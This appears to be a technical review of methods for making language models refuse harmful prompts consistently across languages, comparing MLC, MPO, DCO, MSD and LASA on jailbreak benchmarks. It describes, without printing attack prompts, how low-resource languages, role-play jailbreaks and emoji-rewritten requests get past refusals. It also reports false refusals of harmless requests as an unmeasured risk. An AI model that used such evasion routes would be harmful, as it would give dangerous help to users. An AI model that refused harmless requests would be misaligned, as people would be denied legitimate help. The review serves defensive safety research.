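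They compared DPO plus MLC with the original model, with DPO on English alone, and with two methods that also train on answers in the other languages:

- SDRRL takes the model's own English answers, translates them, and fine-tunes the model on mixed pairs of English and translated prompts and answers.
- MPO, from Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measures how much more probable a safe answer is than an unsafe one. It trains the model to make this gap in each language match the gap in English.

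All the methods used prompts from the same dataset. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that some baselines may do worse here than in their original papers because the data differ.

### Safety on the held-out prompts

GPT-4o scored each answer to the 180 test prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and scores above 5 counted as safe. The table shows the safety rate, in percent, for English and the five low-resource languages, and the average over all ten languages.

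| Model and method | English | Bengali | Swahili | Urdu | Pashto | Kurdish | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 93.33 | 53.33 | 6.11 | 33.89 | 21.11 | 12.22 | 59.55 |
| Qwen, SDRRL | 57.22 | 72.22 | 64.44 | 75.56 | 69.44 | 61.11 | 70.28 |
| Qwen, MPO | 81.11 | 77.22 | 4.44 | 70.56 | 59.44 | 42.78 | 65.50 |
| Qwen, DPO | 99.44 | 70.56 | 7.22 | 50.56 | 30.00 | 17.22 | 66.44 |
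| Qwen, DPO + MLC | 99.44 | 95.00 | 92.78 | 92.78 | 91.11 | 97.22 | 95.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 95.56 | 92.22 | 94.44 | 93.89 | 41.11 | 18.89 | 81.78 |
| Gemma, SDRRL | 51.11 | 81.67 | 72.77 | 80.00 | 76.67 | 72.78 | 71.94 |
| Gemma, MPO | 89.44 | 85.00 | 76.67 | 83.33 | 70.56 | 42.22 | 78.95 |
| Gemma, DPO | 95.00 | 91.98 | 90.91 | 92.51 | 48.66 | 16.58 | 81.52 |
| Gemma, DPO + MLC | 98.33 | 95.56 | 95.56 | 97.22 | 95.00 | 95.00 | 96.83 |

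DPO on English alone made Qwen safer in English and somewhat safer in Bengali and Urdu, but hardly changed Swahili. Adding the MLC loss raised the number of safe Swahili answers from 13 to 167 out of 180. On Gemma, which already did well in Bengali, Swahili and Urdu, almost all the improvement came from Pashto and Kurdish. Compared with DPO alone, English stayed as safe on Qwen and became slightly safer on Gemma, so letting the English vectors move did no visible harm to English safety.

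Safety rates also varied less between languages. On Qwen, the standard deviation of the ten rates was about 35 points with DPO and 2.7 points with DPO plus MLC. Bu and colleagues report the variance on a different scale, as 12.44 and 0.07. One of their tables gives the second figure as 0.70, but the individual rates show that 0.07 is correct.

An average can hide disagreement on particular prompts, so they also measure pairwise agreement (PAG). For one prompt in m languages,

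PAG = (number of language pairs with the same safety verdict) / (m(m − 1) / 2)

Ten languages make 45 pairs. If nine answers are safe and one is unsafe, 36 pairs agree and PAG is 0.8. If five are safe and five are unsafe, 20 pairs agree and PAG is 0.44, the lowest possible value for ten languages. The average PAG over all test prompts was 0.50 for the original Qwen, close to that minimum. It was 0.54 with DPO and 0.97 with DPO plus MLC. For Gemma, the average was 0.74 originally, 0.78 with DPO, and 0.999 with DPO plus MLC. A high PAG doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a model that answers every harmful request in all ten languages also has a PAG of 1.

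Some of the Gemma figures are inconsistent. The ten safety rates with MLC average 96.51%, not 96.83%. Two languages with safety rates of 98.33% and 95.00% must disagree on at least 3.33% of prompts, so across all 45 pairs, the published rates limit PAG to at most about 0.985, below the reported 0.999. Most of the rates for Gemma with DPO do not correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 180, so the test sets may have differed slightly. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the gains in Pashto and Kurdish.

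### A second test and languages outside the training data

MultiJail is a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers translated from English into nine languages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues built it for *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), mostly from the opening lines of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from an AI system. The MLC training data included five of its ten languages (English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili) but not Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai or Vietnamese. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

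| Method | Qwen: trained languages | Qwen: untrained languages | Gemma: trained languages | Gemma: untrained languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.27 | 8.06 | 4.38 | 4.13 |
| SDRRL | 16.88 | 8.38 | 20.19 | 28.89 |
| MPO | 4.19 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 2.48 |
| DPO | 10.54 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 2.79 |
| DPO + MLC | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Across the five untrained languages, Qwen with MLC gave 8 unsafe answers to 1,575 prompts. This is good evidence that the effect reaches languages outside the training data, but Qwen was already fairly safe in those languages. Its original ASR was between 5.71% and 10.16% in all five, compared with 30.79% in Swahili and 33.02% in Bengali. DPO on English alone removed more than half of the unsafe answers in the untrained languages. Javanese is the only low-resource language among them, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method would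 affect an untrained language such as Amharic or Khmer.

### Model size, training method and cost

Bu and colleagues repeated the experiment on two smaller Qwen 2.5 models. These are safety rates on the held-out prompts, in percent.

| Model size | Average: original → DPO → DPO + MLC | Swahili: original → DPO → DPO + MLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 50.17 → 66.50 → 94.11 | 17.22 → 40.56 → 91.67 |
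| 3 billion | 53.67 → 63.67 → 92.45 | 6.67 → 17.78 → 85.56 |
| 7 billion | 59.55 → 66.44 → 95.94 | 6.11 → 7.22 → 92.78 |

English-only DPO improved Swahili by 23 points on the smallest model but by only one point on the largest. Bu and colleagues suggest that small models have to share more of their internal components between languages, while larger ones can keep separate components for each. If that is right, a loss that connects the languages directly becomes more useful as models grow. But three sizes from one model family are weak evidence of a trend, and the largest model they tested, Gemma, has only 9 billion parameters.

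The MLC loss also helped when combined with SFT or two other preference methods, SimPO and ORPO, instead of DPO. Results were better with DPO and SimPO than with SFT and ORPO. This would be expected if the MLC loss spreads the safety gained from English training to other languages, because their safety would then be limited by how safe that training makes the model in English.

The consistency loss needs little training text. DPO on English used about 0.59 million tokens, and adding the translated prompts raised this to about 1.8 million. Bu and colleagues put MPO at about 15 million tokens because it also needs translated answers, but that figure depends on the dataset as well as the method. Zhao and colleagues trained MPO on only 100 prompts in seven languages.

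### Two judges and one garbled answer

MPO's Swahili results on Qwen reveal a problem with the measurements. Only 4.44% of its answers to the held-out prompts were safe, the worst result of any method in the comparison. But its ASR on MultiJail was the best, at 0.32%, or one unsafe answer in 315, slightly ahead of DPO plus MLC at 0.63%.

The two tests use different prompts, but the instructions for the judge probably explain most of the contradiction. On the held-out prompts, GPT-4o gives a single score. Its instructions list 14 kinds of harm and also tell it to give a higher score when the answer follows the user's instructions and is helpful. They don't cover answers that make no sense. Under a literal reading, harmless gibberish should pass, but a judge that also rewards helpfulness may well give it a low score.

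On MultiJail, GPT-4o labels each answer "safe", "unsafe" or "invalid", where "invalid" means that the answer isn't a natural sentence or is unrelated to the question. Only unsafe answers count towards the attack success rate (ASR). A garbled Swahili answer can therefore count as a failure on the held-out prompts but not on MultiJail.

| Answer to a harmful prompt | Held-out prompts: likely verdict | MultiJail: effect on ASR |
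|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | Safe | None |
| Harmful instructions | Unsafe | Raises it |
| Garbled or irrelevant text | Often a low score, so unsafe | None |

Bu and colleagues do not report how many answers were invalid, but we can get a good idea from tests by Zhao and colleagues. Zhao's team also ran the original Qwen 2.5 7B on MultiJail with a GPT-4o judge, but counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks.

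| Language | ASR without invalid answers, Bu and colleagues (%) | ASR with irrelevant answers, Zhao and colleagues (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.30 | 12.70 | 5.40 |
| Chinese | 4.76 | 10.16 | 5.40 |
| Arabic | 10.48 | 15.87 | 5.39 |
| Korean | 5.71 | 15.87 | 10.16 |
| Bengali | 33.02 | 73.02 | 40.00 |
| Swahili | 30.79 | 98.10 | 67.31 |

Qwen rarely produces nonsense in English, so the difference of about five points there must come from other details of the two evaluations. The much larger differences in Bengali and Swahili suggest that many of the answers in those languages were irrelevant or garbled, which Zhao and colleagues observed directly. Their other tests also show that Qwen is weak in Swahili. On a set of open-ended tasks scored from 1 to 10, it got 7.77 in English and 2.37 in Swahili.

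When irrelevant answers count toward the attack success rate (ASR), MPO lowered Qwen's Swahili ASR only from 98.10% to 92.38%. Bu and colleagues report an ASR of 0.32% for the same method, so their figure probably reflects irrelevant answers more than refusals. MPO works much better when the model knows the language. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the Swahili ASR from 37.78% to 10.79%, with irrelevant answers counted the same way.

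Deng and colleagues had warned about this when they introduced the test. They designed it for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gave few invalid answers in most languages, but weaker models often gave invalid answers. In Swahili, 64.13% of the answers from SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, were invalid, 30.48% were unsafe and 5.40% were safe. Llama 2 had the lowest average unsafe rate of the models tested, at 2.82%, but 22.47% of its answers were invalid, so they could not tell how much of the low rate was due to safe behavior.

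This problem casts less doubt on the result for DPO plus MLC than on the one for MPO, because DPO plus MLC does well on both tests. A model that produced mostly garbled Swahili would be unlikely to get a safety rate of 92.78% from a judge that had failed most of MPO's answers. Many of the answers from DPO plus MLC must at least be coherent, although some are in English and ask the user to rephrase the question.

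### The missing test on harmless requests

Bu and colleagues do not report how often their models refuse harmless requests. None of their safety measures would detect a model that refused everything, since it would have a safety rate near 100%, an ASR of 0 and a PAG of 1. Qwen's English score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was almost unchanged, so the model clearly did not start refusing everything in English. But exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, and false refusals are most likely for harmless questions that do, such as how to store a poisonous cleaning product safely.

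There are several reasons to suspect that false refusals increased in low-resource languages. The training prompts had all drawn unsafe answers, and the loss has no term to keep harmless requests separate from them. Bu and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that the model sometimes seemed to refuse harmful requests because it could not clearly interpret them. Such a model will also refuse harmless requests it cannot clearly interpret. The safety rate stayed above 95% when they deliberately damaged 30% of the training translations, which suggests that the refusals do not depend on interpreting the prompt precisely.

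Qwen also had this tendency before any MLC training. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless prompts in all 11 non-English languages tested, while Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful ones.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measures false refusals in each language, using harmless prompts that differ only slightly from harmful ones. An instruction-tuned Llama model refused 25.0% of these prompts in Amharic, 20.8% in Bengali and 5.9% in Chinese. After multilingual safety training with the paper's template-based method, the rates were 0.0%, 1.1% and 0.0%. Safety training in many languages can therefore reduce false refusals, but without a similar test we cannot tell whether the MLC loss reduced or increased them.

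## Matching output probabilities instead of hidden states

An output consistency loss penalizes differences between a model's output probabilities in two languages, rather than differences between its hidden states. In each training step, the model runs on an English prompt and its Swahili translation, and the loss compares the probabilities of the possible outputs. This acts on behaviour more directly than a loss on hidden states does. Liu and Niehues found that hidden states can become much more alike while behaviour changes little.

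### Measuring the difference

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

Here y runs over the possible outputs. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

In the simplest case there are only two outputs, refusing and complying. If a model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.95 in English and 0.40 in Swahili, then

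KL(English ‖ Swahili) = 0.95 log(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.60) ≈ 0.70

KL(Swahili ‖ English) = 0.40 log(0.40/0.95) + 0.60 log(0.60/0.05) ≈ 1.14

The order matters because KL divergence weights each log ratio by the outcome's probability under the first distribution. The second divergence is larger because the Swahili distribution puts 0.60 on complying, which is very unlikely under the English one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by averaging the KL divergences from P and from Q to their midpoint. It is about 0.19 here and cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69.

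### Why English should stay fixed

All these divergences are zero whenever the two refusal probabilities are equal, whether both are 0.95 or both are 0. The gradients determine which way training moves the probabilities, and they are easiest to see in log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], which are 2.94 for English and −0.41 for Swahili. The table shows how strongly each loss raises or lowers the log-odds of refusal at the start of training.

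| Loss | Push on English | Push on Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| KL(English ‖ Swahili), both free to move | −0.16 | +0.55 |
| KL(Swahili ‖ English), both free to move | −0.55 | +0.80 |
| Sum of the two, both free to move | −0.71 | +1.35 |
| KL(English ‖ Swahili), English fixed | 0 | +0.55 |
| KL(Swahili ‖ English), English fixed | 0 | +0.80 |

Every loss that adjusts the probabilities in both languages also makes the English refusal less likely. Treating the English probabilities as constants, which is called stopping the gradient, prevents this. The loss then acts only on the Swahili probability and raises it towards 0.95.

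With the English distribution held fixed, KL(Swahili ‖ English) gives a larger gradient on the Swahili refusal logit than KL(English ‖ Swahili) in this example, but a smaller one when Swahili refusals are very rare. If the model refuses in Swahili with probability 0.01, the gradient's magnitude is 0.07 for KL(Swahili ‖ English) and 0.94 for KL(English ‖ Swahili).

### The token-position problem

A generative model produces a refusal token by token, with a probability distribution at each position, so it has no single output for "refuse". An English refusal might be "I can't help with that" and a Swahili one "Siwezi kukusaidia na hilo". The English answer starts with the token "I" and the Swahili answer with a piece of "Siwezi", a single word for "I can't". A loss that matched the two distributions at the first position would train the model to answer Swahili prompts in English. Later positions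 don't correspond either, because the answers differ in length and word order.

An output loss therefore needs something that both languages share. That can be a class label, the decision to refuse, the relative probabilities of whole translated answers, or one fixed answer that the model scores under both prompts.

### Class labels

*Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) presents xTune, a method that fine-tunes the encoder XLM-R on tasks with class labels, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These three labels are the same in every language, so the loss can compare their probabilities for an English example and its translation.

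The loss adds the KL divergences in both directions and treats the first distribution in each as a constant. This improves training slightly, but it doesn't make English an anchor, because each language is the constant in only one of the two terms. In the refusal example, the loss would push English down and Swahili up by 0.55 each, and the two would meet halfway, at a refusal probability of about 0.78.

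With xTune's consistency loss, the base-size XLM-R scored 80.5% on the inference task, up from 78.8% with ordinary training on English and translated examples. Its score on recognizing paraphrases rose from 88.4% to 89.3%. Comparing translations may not account for all of this gain, since xTune also compares examples with other altered versions, such as sentences with some words replaced by foreign ones.

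Zheng and colleagues did not apply this loss to translations when the task was to mark an answer's position in a passage, because the positions in two languages don't match. Their second training stage avoids the problem by comparing two models, one of them frozen from the first stage, on the same text, so every token position lines up. Later methods for generative models rely on the same idea.

### The decision to refuse

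A loss on the decision alone would compare one number per language, the probability of refusing, as in the worked example. This probability is hard to compute. Adding up the probabilities of common refusal openings would miss refusals that start differently. Another option is to sample several answers and count the refusals, but a count has no gradient, so training would need reinforcement learning, which rewards sampled answers.

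*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) proposes such a reward for reasoning problems. The reward compares the distribution of final answers in one language with the distribution in English or in all languages together. For safety, it could compare how often the model refuses or complies instead of comparing final answers.

MPO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, comes close to comparing decisions without any sampling. It takes the average log-probability per token of a safe answer, subtracts that of an unsafe one, and matches this gap between languages. If these were the only two possible answers and the log-probabilities were summed over tokens instead of averaged, the gap would equal the log-odds of refusal.

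On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, and the attack success rates (ASR) on the same 100 prompts were 9% and 57%, respectively. MPO penalizes the squared difference between the Swahili gap, multiplied by a constant, and the English gap in a frozen copy of the model. A second term keeps the hidden states of English prompts close to their original values. MPO reduced average ASR on six MultiJail languages from 31.91% to 5.98%, while DPO on the same data reduced it to 14.65%. MPO also reduced ASR in English, from 14.60% to 2.22%.

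### Whole answers and the choice of anchor

Direct consistency optimization (DCO) extends the comparison to any number of candidate answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, designed it to make factual answers agree, and did not test refusals. For an English answer and its Swahili translation, the English target is

log target = log p(English answer) + β log p(Swahili answer) + constant

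The original model computes both probabilities, each from the prompt in the corresponding language. The Swahili target has the same form, with the languages swapped and its own β. A small β keeps the model's behaviour in a language close to the original, while a large β moves it toward the model's behaviour in the other language.

In the refusal example with both strengths at 1, the log-odds add up to 2.54, so both languages get a target refusal probability of 0.93. A strength of 0.1 for English and 10 for Swahili leaves the English target at 0.948 and raises the Swahili target to almost 1. This could be a problem for harmless requests, because if the model wrongly refuses one with probability 0.60 in English and 0.50 in Swahili, the same strengths raise the Swahili target to 0.98.

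DCO made answers more consistent in all nine models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. On a multilingual knowledge test, aligning English with one other language at a time raised Qwen2.5-14B's consistency score from 68.6 to 81.2 and its accuracy by 1.6 points in English and 8.5 points in the other languages. Training it only on 390 microeconomics questions raised its consistency by 10 to 11 points in anatomy, genetics and mathematics.

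An experiment with English and Swahili shows how much the anchor matters. Before training, the consistency score, which compares how the model ranks candidate answers in the two languages, was 49.4.

| Anchor | Change in English accuracy (points) | Change in Swahili accuracy (points) | Consistency after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal strengths) | −4.80 | +2.29 | 59.2 |
| English | Slight gain | +4.24 | 56.6 |
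| Swahili | −11.74 | +0.18 | 59.5 |

The Swahili anchor gave the highest consistency score but by far the worst results in English, so the consistency score, like pairwise agreement, is a poor basis for choosing a method.

Using the majority answer as the training target is also risky. CALM, an earlier method that Liu, Qi and colleagues used as a baseline, trains each language towards the most common answer across languages. With 12 languages on Llama-3.1-8B, it raised consistency by 3.0 points but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in English and 5.0 points in the other languages. If a model refuses a harmful request only in the few languages it handles best, the majority answer would be to comply.

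### One answer scored under two prompts

The most direct test of an output loss on multilingual refusals comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. Their method, MSD, uses two copies of a model, a student that learns and a frozen teacher. For a harmful prompt in Bengali, training works as follows:

1. The student receives only the Bengali prompt. The teacher receives the Bengali prompt, its English translation, and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali.
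2. One of them writes a response. In the on-policy version this is the student, and in the off-policy version it is the teacher.
3. Both copies compute next-token probabilities at every position of that response.
4. The program averages KL(student ‖ teacher) over the positions and updates the student to lower it.

Both copies score the same text, so their token positions match. The average gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student assigns a low probability to the teacher's top-ranked token. These tokens tend to express a refusal or a judgment of harm.

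The training prompts were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, with no written answers in any language. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail in percent, with invalid answers counted as successful attacks. Swahili was not in the training data.

| Model | Average of ten languages: original → off-policy / on-policy | Swahili: original → off-policy / on-policy |
|---|---|---|
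| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.26 → 10.41 / 5.94 | 99.05 → 53.33 / 33.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.68 → 9.90 / 10.04 | 94.92 → 63.81 / 67.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.03 → 8.86 / 2.48 | 32.06 → 13.65 / 3.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.21 → 2.92 / 2.03 | 69.52 → 6.03 / 4.13 |

Both versions had a lower average ASR than every other method tested on each model, including DPO and MPO. In Javanese, another low-resource language not used in training, on-policy training reduced Llama 3's ASR from 39.37% to 5.08%. This is better evidence of transfer to weak languages than the MLC experiments provide.

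The high Swahili figures for Qwen mostly reflect garbled or irrelevant answers. After on-policy training, 27.62% of Qwen 2.5's Swahili answers were invalid and 5.71% were unsafe. With DPO plus MLC, 0.63% of the same model's answers on the same test were unsafe, but the training data included Swahili prompts. Qin and colleagues did not include the MLC loss in their comparison, so the two methods have not been directly compared.

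In MSD, the teacher sees extra instructions as well as both prompts, and much of the benefit comes from those instructions. A version that gave the teacher the English translation but no instructions did worse. On Llama 3 8B, its ASR was 6.98%, and accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.17% to 30.31%. With the instructions, accuracy stayed at 48.16%. Qwen3-8B kept its general ability either way, but its ASR was 15.59% without the instructions and 10.04% with them.

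Freezing the teacher matters even more. In one variant on Qwen3-8B, the teacher's parameters moved 5% of the way towards the student's at each update. Average ASR rose to 35.49%, compared with 21.68% for the untrained model. No gradient reached the teacher directly, so stopping the gradient is not enough if the teacher's parameters still change.

The choice of divergence made less difference. On Qwen3-8B, ASR was 10.04% with KL(student ‖ teacher), 10.85% with Jensen–Shannon and 12.79% with KL(teacher ‖ student), and the order was the same on Llama 3. According to *PolicyAlign* (2026), a safety method that also uses a model as its own teacher, KL(student ‖ teacher) suits safety training because it concentrates the student on answers the teacher is confident about, and the student doesn't need to reproduce every answer the teacher might give.

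MSD's main drawbacks are that it needs translated prompts and takes longer to train. For Llama 3, one pass through the training data on one GPU took 2.10 hours with MSD and 1.35 hours with DPO. When each was trained for 30 minutes, MSD still had a lower ASR, at 2.69% compared with 11.09% for DPO. Another risk is false refusal, because a teacher that is better at refusing harmful prompts may also refuse too many harmless ones.

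Training on written refusals is not a safe substitute for this kind of training. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that fine-tuning open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, using prompts from XSafety, which MSD also uses, made the models less safe.

### When the teacher follows the student

On-policy training has a weakness that is easier to see in mathematics. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same design to school mathematics in 17 African languages. The teacher sees the English problem and a worked solution, and the student writes the answer that both copies of the model score. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts was right. The share solved rose from 9.11% to 15.53% on Qwen3-1.7B and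 from 19.41% to 23.55% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 19.20% to 20.61% on Qwen3-4B.

The teacher has to score each token in the context of what the student has already generated. In *Knowing When to Teach*, Kim (2026) found that as the student's mistakes accumulate, the teacher may start to continue them instead of correcting them. This happens earlier in lower-resource languages. Kim therefore trains only on the opening part of an answer, and only if the teacher can still reach the correct solution from there.

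The same could happen with refusals. If the student has already written two sentences of harmful instructions in Swahili, the teacher may assign a higher probability to a third than to a refusal. Off-policy training avoids this because the teacher generates the answer. But on-policy MSD had a lower average ASR than off-policy MSD on three of the four models, so the problem was probably not severe there.

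### Outputs compared with activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, provide the closest controlled comparison between matching outputs and matching hidden states, though it is not multilingual. Each pair has a plain harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak, such as a role-play meant to get around refusals. They kept only pairs where the model refused the plain version and answered the jailbreak, so that the plain version was a safe anchor.

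The output method fine-tunes the model to respond to the jailbreak prompt with its own answer to the plain prompt. It uses the ordinary SFT loss on that answer rather than a KL divergence between full distributions. The activation method penalizes the squared distance between the two prompts' hidden states at every layer, with the plain prompt's states fixed at their original values. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from WildJailbreak that each model answered.

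| Model | ASR (%): original / output / activation | Harmless prompts answered (%): original / output / activation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 3.5 / 13.5 | 93.3 / 90.5 / 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 11.0 / 56.3 | 97.1 / 89.4 / 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 2.9 / 52.2 | 98.1 / 73.1 / 95.2 |

Matching outputs stopped many more jailbreaks than matching hidden states but caused more false refusals, especially on Gemini. The size of that increase is uncertain because the harmless set has only 105 prompts. It also depends on the training settings, and some milder settings caused fewer false refusals but kept only part of the safety gain. On a second harmless set, Gemini's answer rate fell from 89.5% to 77.9% with output matching and to 81.4% with hidden-state matching.

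The two methods also change the model differently. In a related experiment that trained Gemma 3 4B not to adopt users' mistaken opinions, output training moved the hidden states of paired prompts further apart. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to both prompts without representing them more similarly. Using both losses on Gemini gave about the same result as output training alone.

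Neither method can be applied to translations unchanged. Output training that used the model's English refusal as the target for a Swahili prompt would teach the model to refuse in English, so the refusal would need to be translated. The activation method compares activations only at the tokens that both prompts share at the end. An English prompt and its Swahili translation usually share only the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, so the loss would cover far fewer positions.

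## Which layers to align

Any method that works on hidden states requires a choice of layer, and published results seem to conflict on which is best. LASA, a method that reads harmfulness from hidden states, works best in the middle of the model. The multilingual consistency (MLC) loss makes a model safest when applied to the last layers. The contrastive loss works about equally well on the middle and last layers.

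### Finding the semantic bottleneck

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the "semantic bottleneck", the layer where hidden states group most strongly by meaning rather than by language. They run a set of requests through the model in several languages and measure, at every layer, how well the hidden states group by request, with all translations of a request together, and how well they group by language.

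The measure is the silhouette score. For one hidden state x,

s(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance from x to the rest of its own group, and b is the average distance from x to the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 if x is much nearer to its own group and negative if x is nearer to another one. A layer's score for a grouping is the average over all hidden states. At the semantic bottleneck, the score for grouping by request exceeds the score for grouping by language by the most.

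Suppose that at an early layer, requests A and B have the hidden states (0, 0) and (0, 1) in English and (4, 0) and (4, 1) in Swahili. The English version of A is at distance 1 from the English version of B and at an average distance of 4.06 from the two Swahili requests, so grouping by language scores (4.06 − 1) / 4.06 ≈ 0.75. It is at distance 4 from its Swahili translation and at an average distance of 2.56 from the two versions of B, so grouping by request scores (2.56 − 4) / 4 ≈ −0.36. The other three hidden states give the same scores by symmetry, so the request score minus the language score is −1.11 for this layer. If a later layer puts the two versions of A at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and the two versions of B at (4, 0) and (4, 1), the scores swap and the difference is +1.11.

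In real models, the score for grouping by language is high near the input, falls in the middle layers and rises again as the model prepares to write in a particular language. The score for grouping by request starts low, peaks in the middle layers and then falls.

| Model | Layers | Semantic bottleneck | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 19 | 67.9% |
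| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 29 | 60.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 42 | 65.6% |

The bottleneck's relative depth falls as Qwen 2.5 models get larger but rises as Qwen3 models do, so half depth is only a rough guess. Liu and Niehues placed their contrastive loss at the middle layer, but the bottleneck in Qwen 2.5 7B is five layers above that. This may be one reason the loss had mixed effects on Qwen's retrieval accuracy.

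The choice of translator matters little. Yang and colleagues found the Llama bottleneck in much the same place whether GPT-4o, Google Translate or the open translation model NLLB translated the prompts.

### How LASA works

A bottleneck shows that the model groups requests by meaning, but not that the grouping includes information about harm. LASA, short for Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, depends on that information being there. It has three steps:

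1. The researchers locate the bottleneck.
2. They freeze the model and train a small classifier to predict from a prompt's hidden state at that layer whether the prompt is harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier adds roughly 0.3% to the number of parameters.
3. They unfreeze the model and train it to answer with the classifier's verdict in view. If the classifier flags a prompt, the program inserts a short note that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

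The third step uses KTO, a preference method that trains on single answers labeled good or bad instead of on compared pairs. The training data combine harmful prompts and refusals with ordinary requests, all in English, Chinese and Korean. The classifier stays in use after training, so LASA adds a component to the model as well as changing its parameters.

LASA relies on the model already placing a Swahili request near its English translation at the bottleneck, so that a classifier trained on three other languages also works in Swahili. It has no loss term that penalizes disagreement between translations.

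This can only work if the model understands Swahili. Across Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a Swahili knowledge test and then levelled off. The fitted curve matches the data closely (R² = 0.988), but a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit a handful of models.

### Results without training in Swahili or Bengali

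Yang and colleagues compared LASA with six methods (SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO and MPO) that used training data in the same three languages. They tested all seven in ten languages on MultiJail and on a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model and test | Ten languages: original / best baseline / LASA | Swahili: original / baselines / LASA | Bengali: original / baselines / LASA |
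|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 21.0 / 3.4 / 1.7 | 46 / 19–38 / 8 | 39 / 9–17 / 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 28.4 / 4.3 / 3.9 | 58 / 23–45 / 16 | 65 / 15–31 / 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiJail | 12.5 / 6.4 / 2.5 | 56 / 44–57 / 13 | 27 / 11–19 / 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench | 25.1 / 7.5 / 5.6 | 86 / 56–79 / 25 | 52 / 14–38 / 16 |

Averaged over both tests, LASA reduced Llama's ASR from 24.7% to 2.8%. Its largest gains over the baselines are in Swahili. On MultiJail, the baselines left Qwen's Swahili ASR, originally 56%, between 44% and 57%, while LASA reduced it to 13%. In Bengali, LASA was clearly better on MultiJail but slightly worse than the best baseline on HarmBench. Almost all the percentages are whole numbers, so each one probably comes from about 100 prompts, and a difference of one or two points in a single language means little. The Swahili gains on Qwen are far too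 large to be chance.

The Swahili figures have another source of error. GPT-4o had to label each answer "safe" or "unsafe", with no option for garbled text, which Qwen often produces in Swahili. In a check of 200 answers from Llama, GPT-4o's labels were correct 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% in Swahili. The figures also can't be compared directly with those for the MLC loss, because the MLC experiments used a different judging scheme and included Swahili prompts in training.

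The gains did not depend much on KTO. When SFT or ORPO replaced it in the third step, average ASR stayed between 2.8% and 4.1% on both models, although Qwen's Swahili ASR ranged from 15.5% to 28.5%. LASA also kept average ASR at about 4% on Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. General ability changed little on average, though on Qwen the multilingual knowledge score rose from 48.8 to 58.3 and the multilingual conversation score fell from 61.1 to 59.4.

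These tests don't measure false refusals. The model learns to follow the warning, so it will probably refuse a harmless prompt that the classifier flags by mistake. The tests also don't compare LASA with an independent filter that flags harmful prompts and inserts the same warning, so we can't tell how much of LASA's gain comes from reading the bottleneck and how much from having any filter.

A classifier at one layer can miss some harmful requests. Yang and colleagues also tested harmful requests rewritten with emojis. When the emojis stood fairly directly for the original words, LASA had an ASR of 3%, as low as any baseline. When the meaning took several steps to work out, its ASR was 11%, compared with 4% for ORPO, possibly because the harmful meaning of such prompts is not yet present at the bottleneck.

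### Three experiments with different layers

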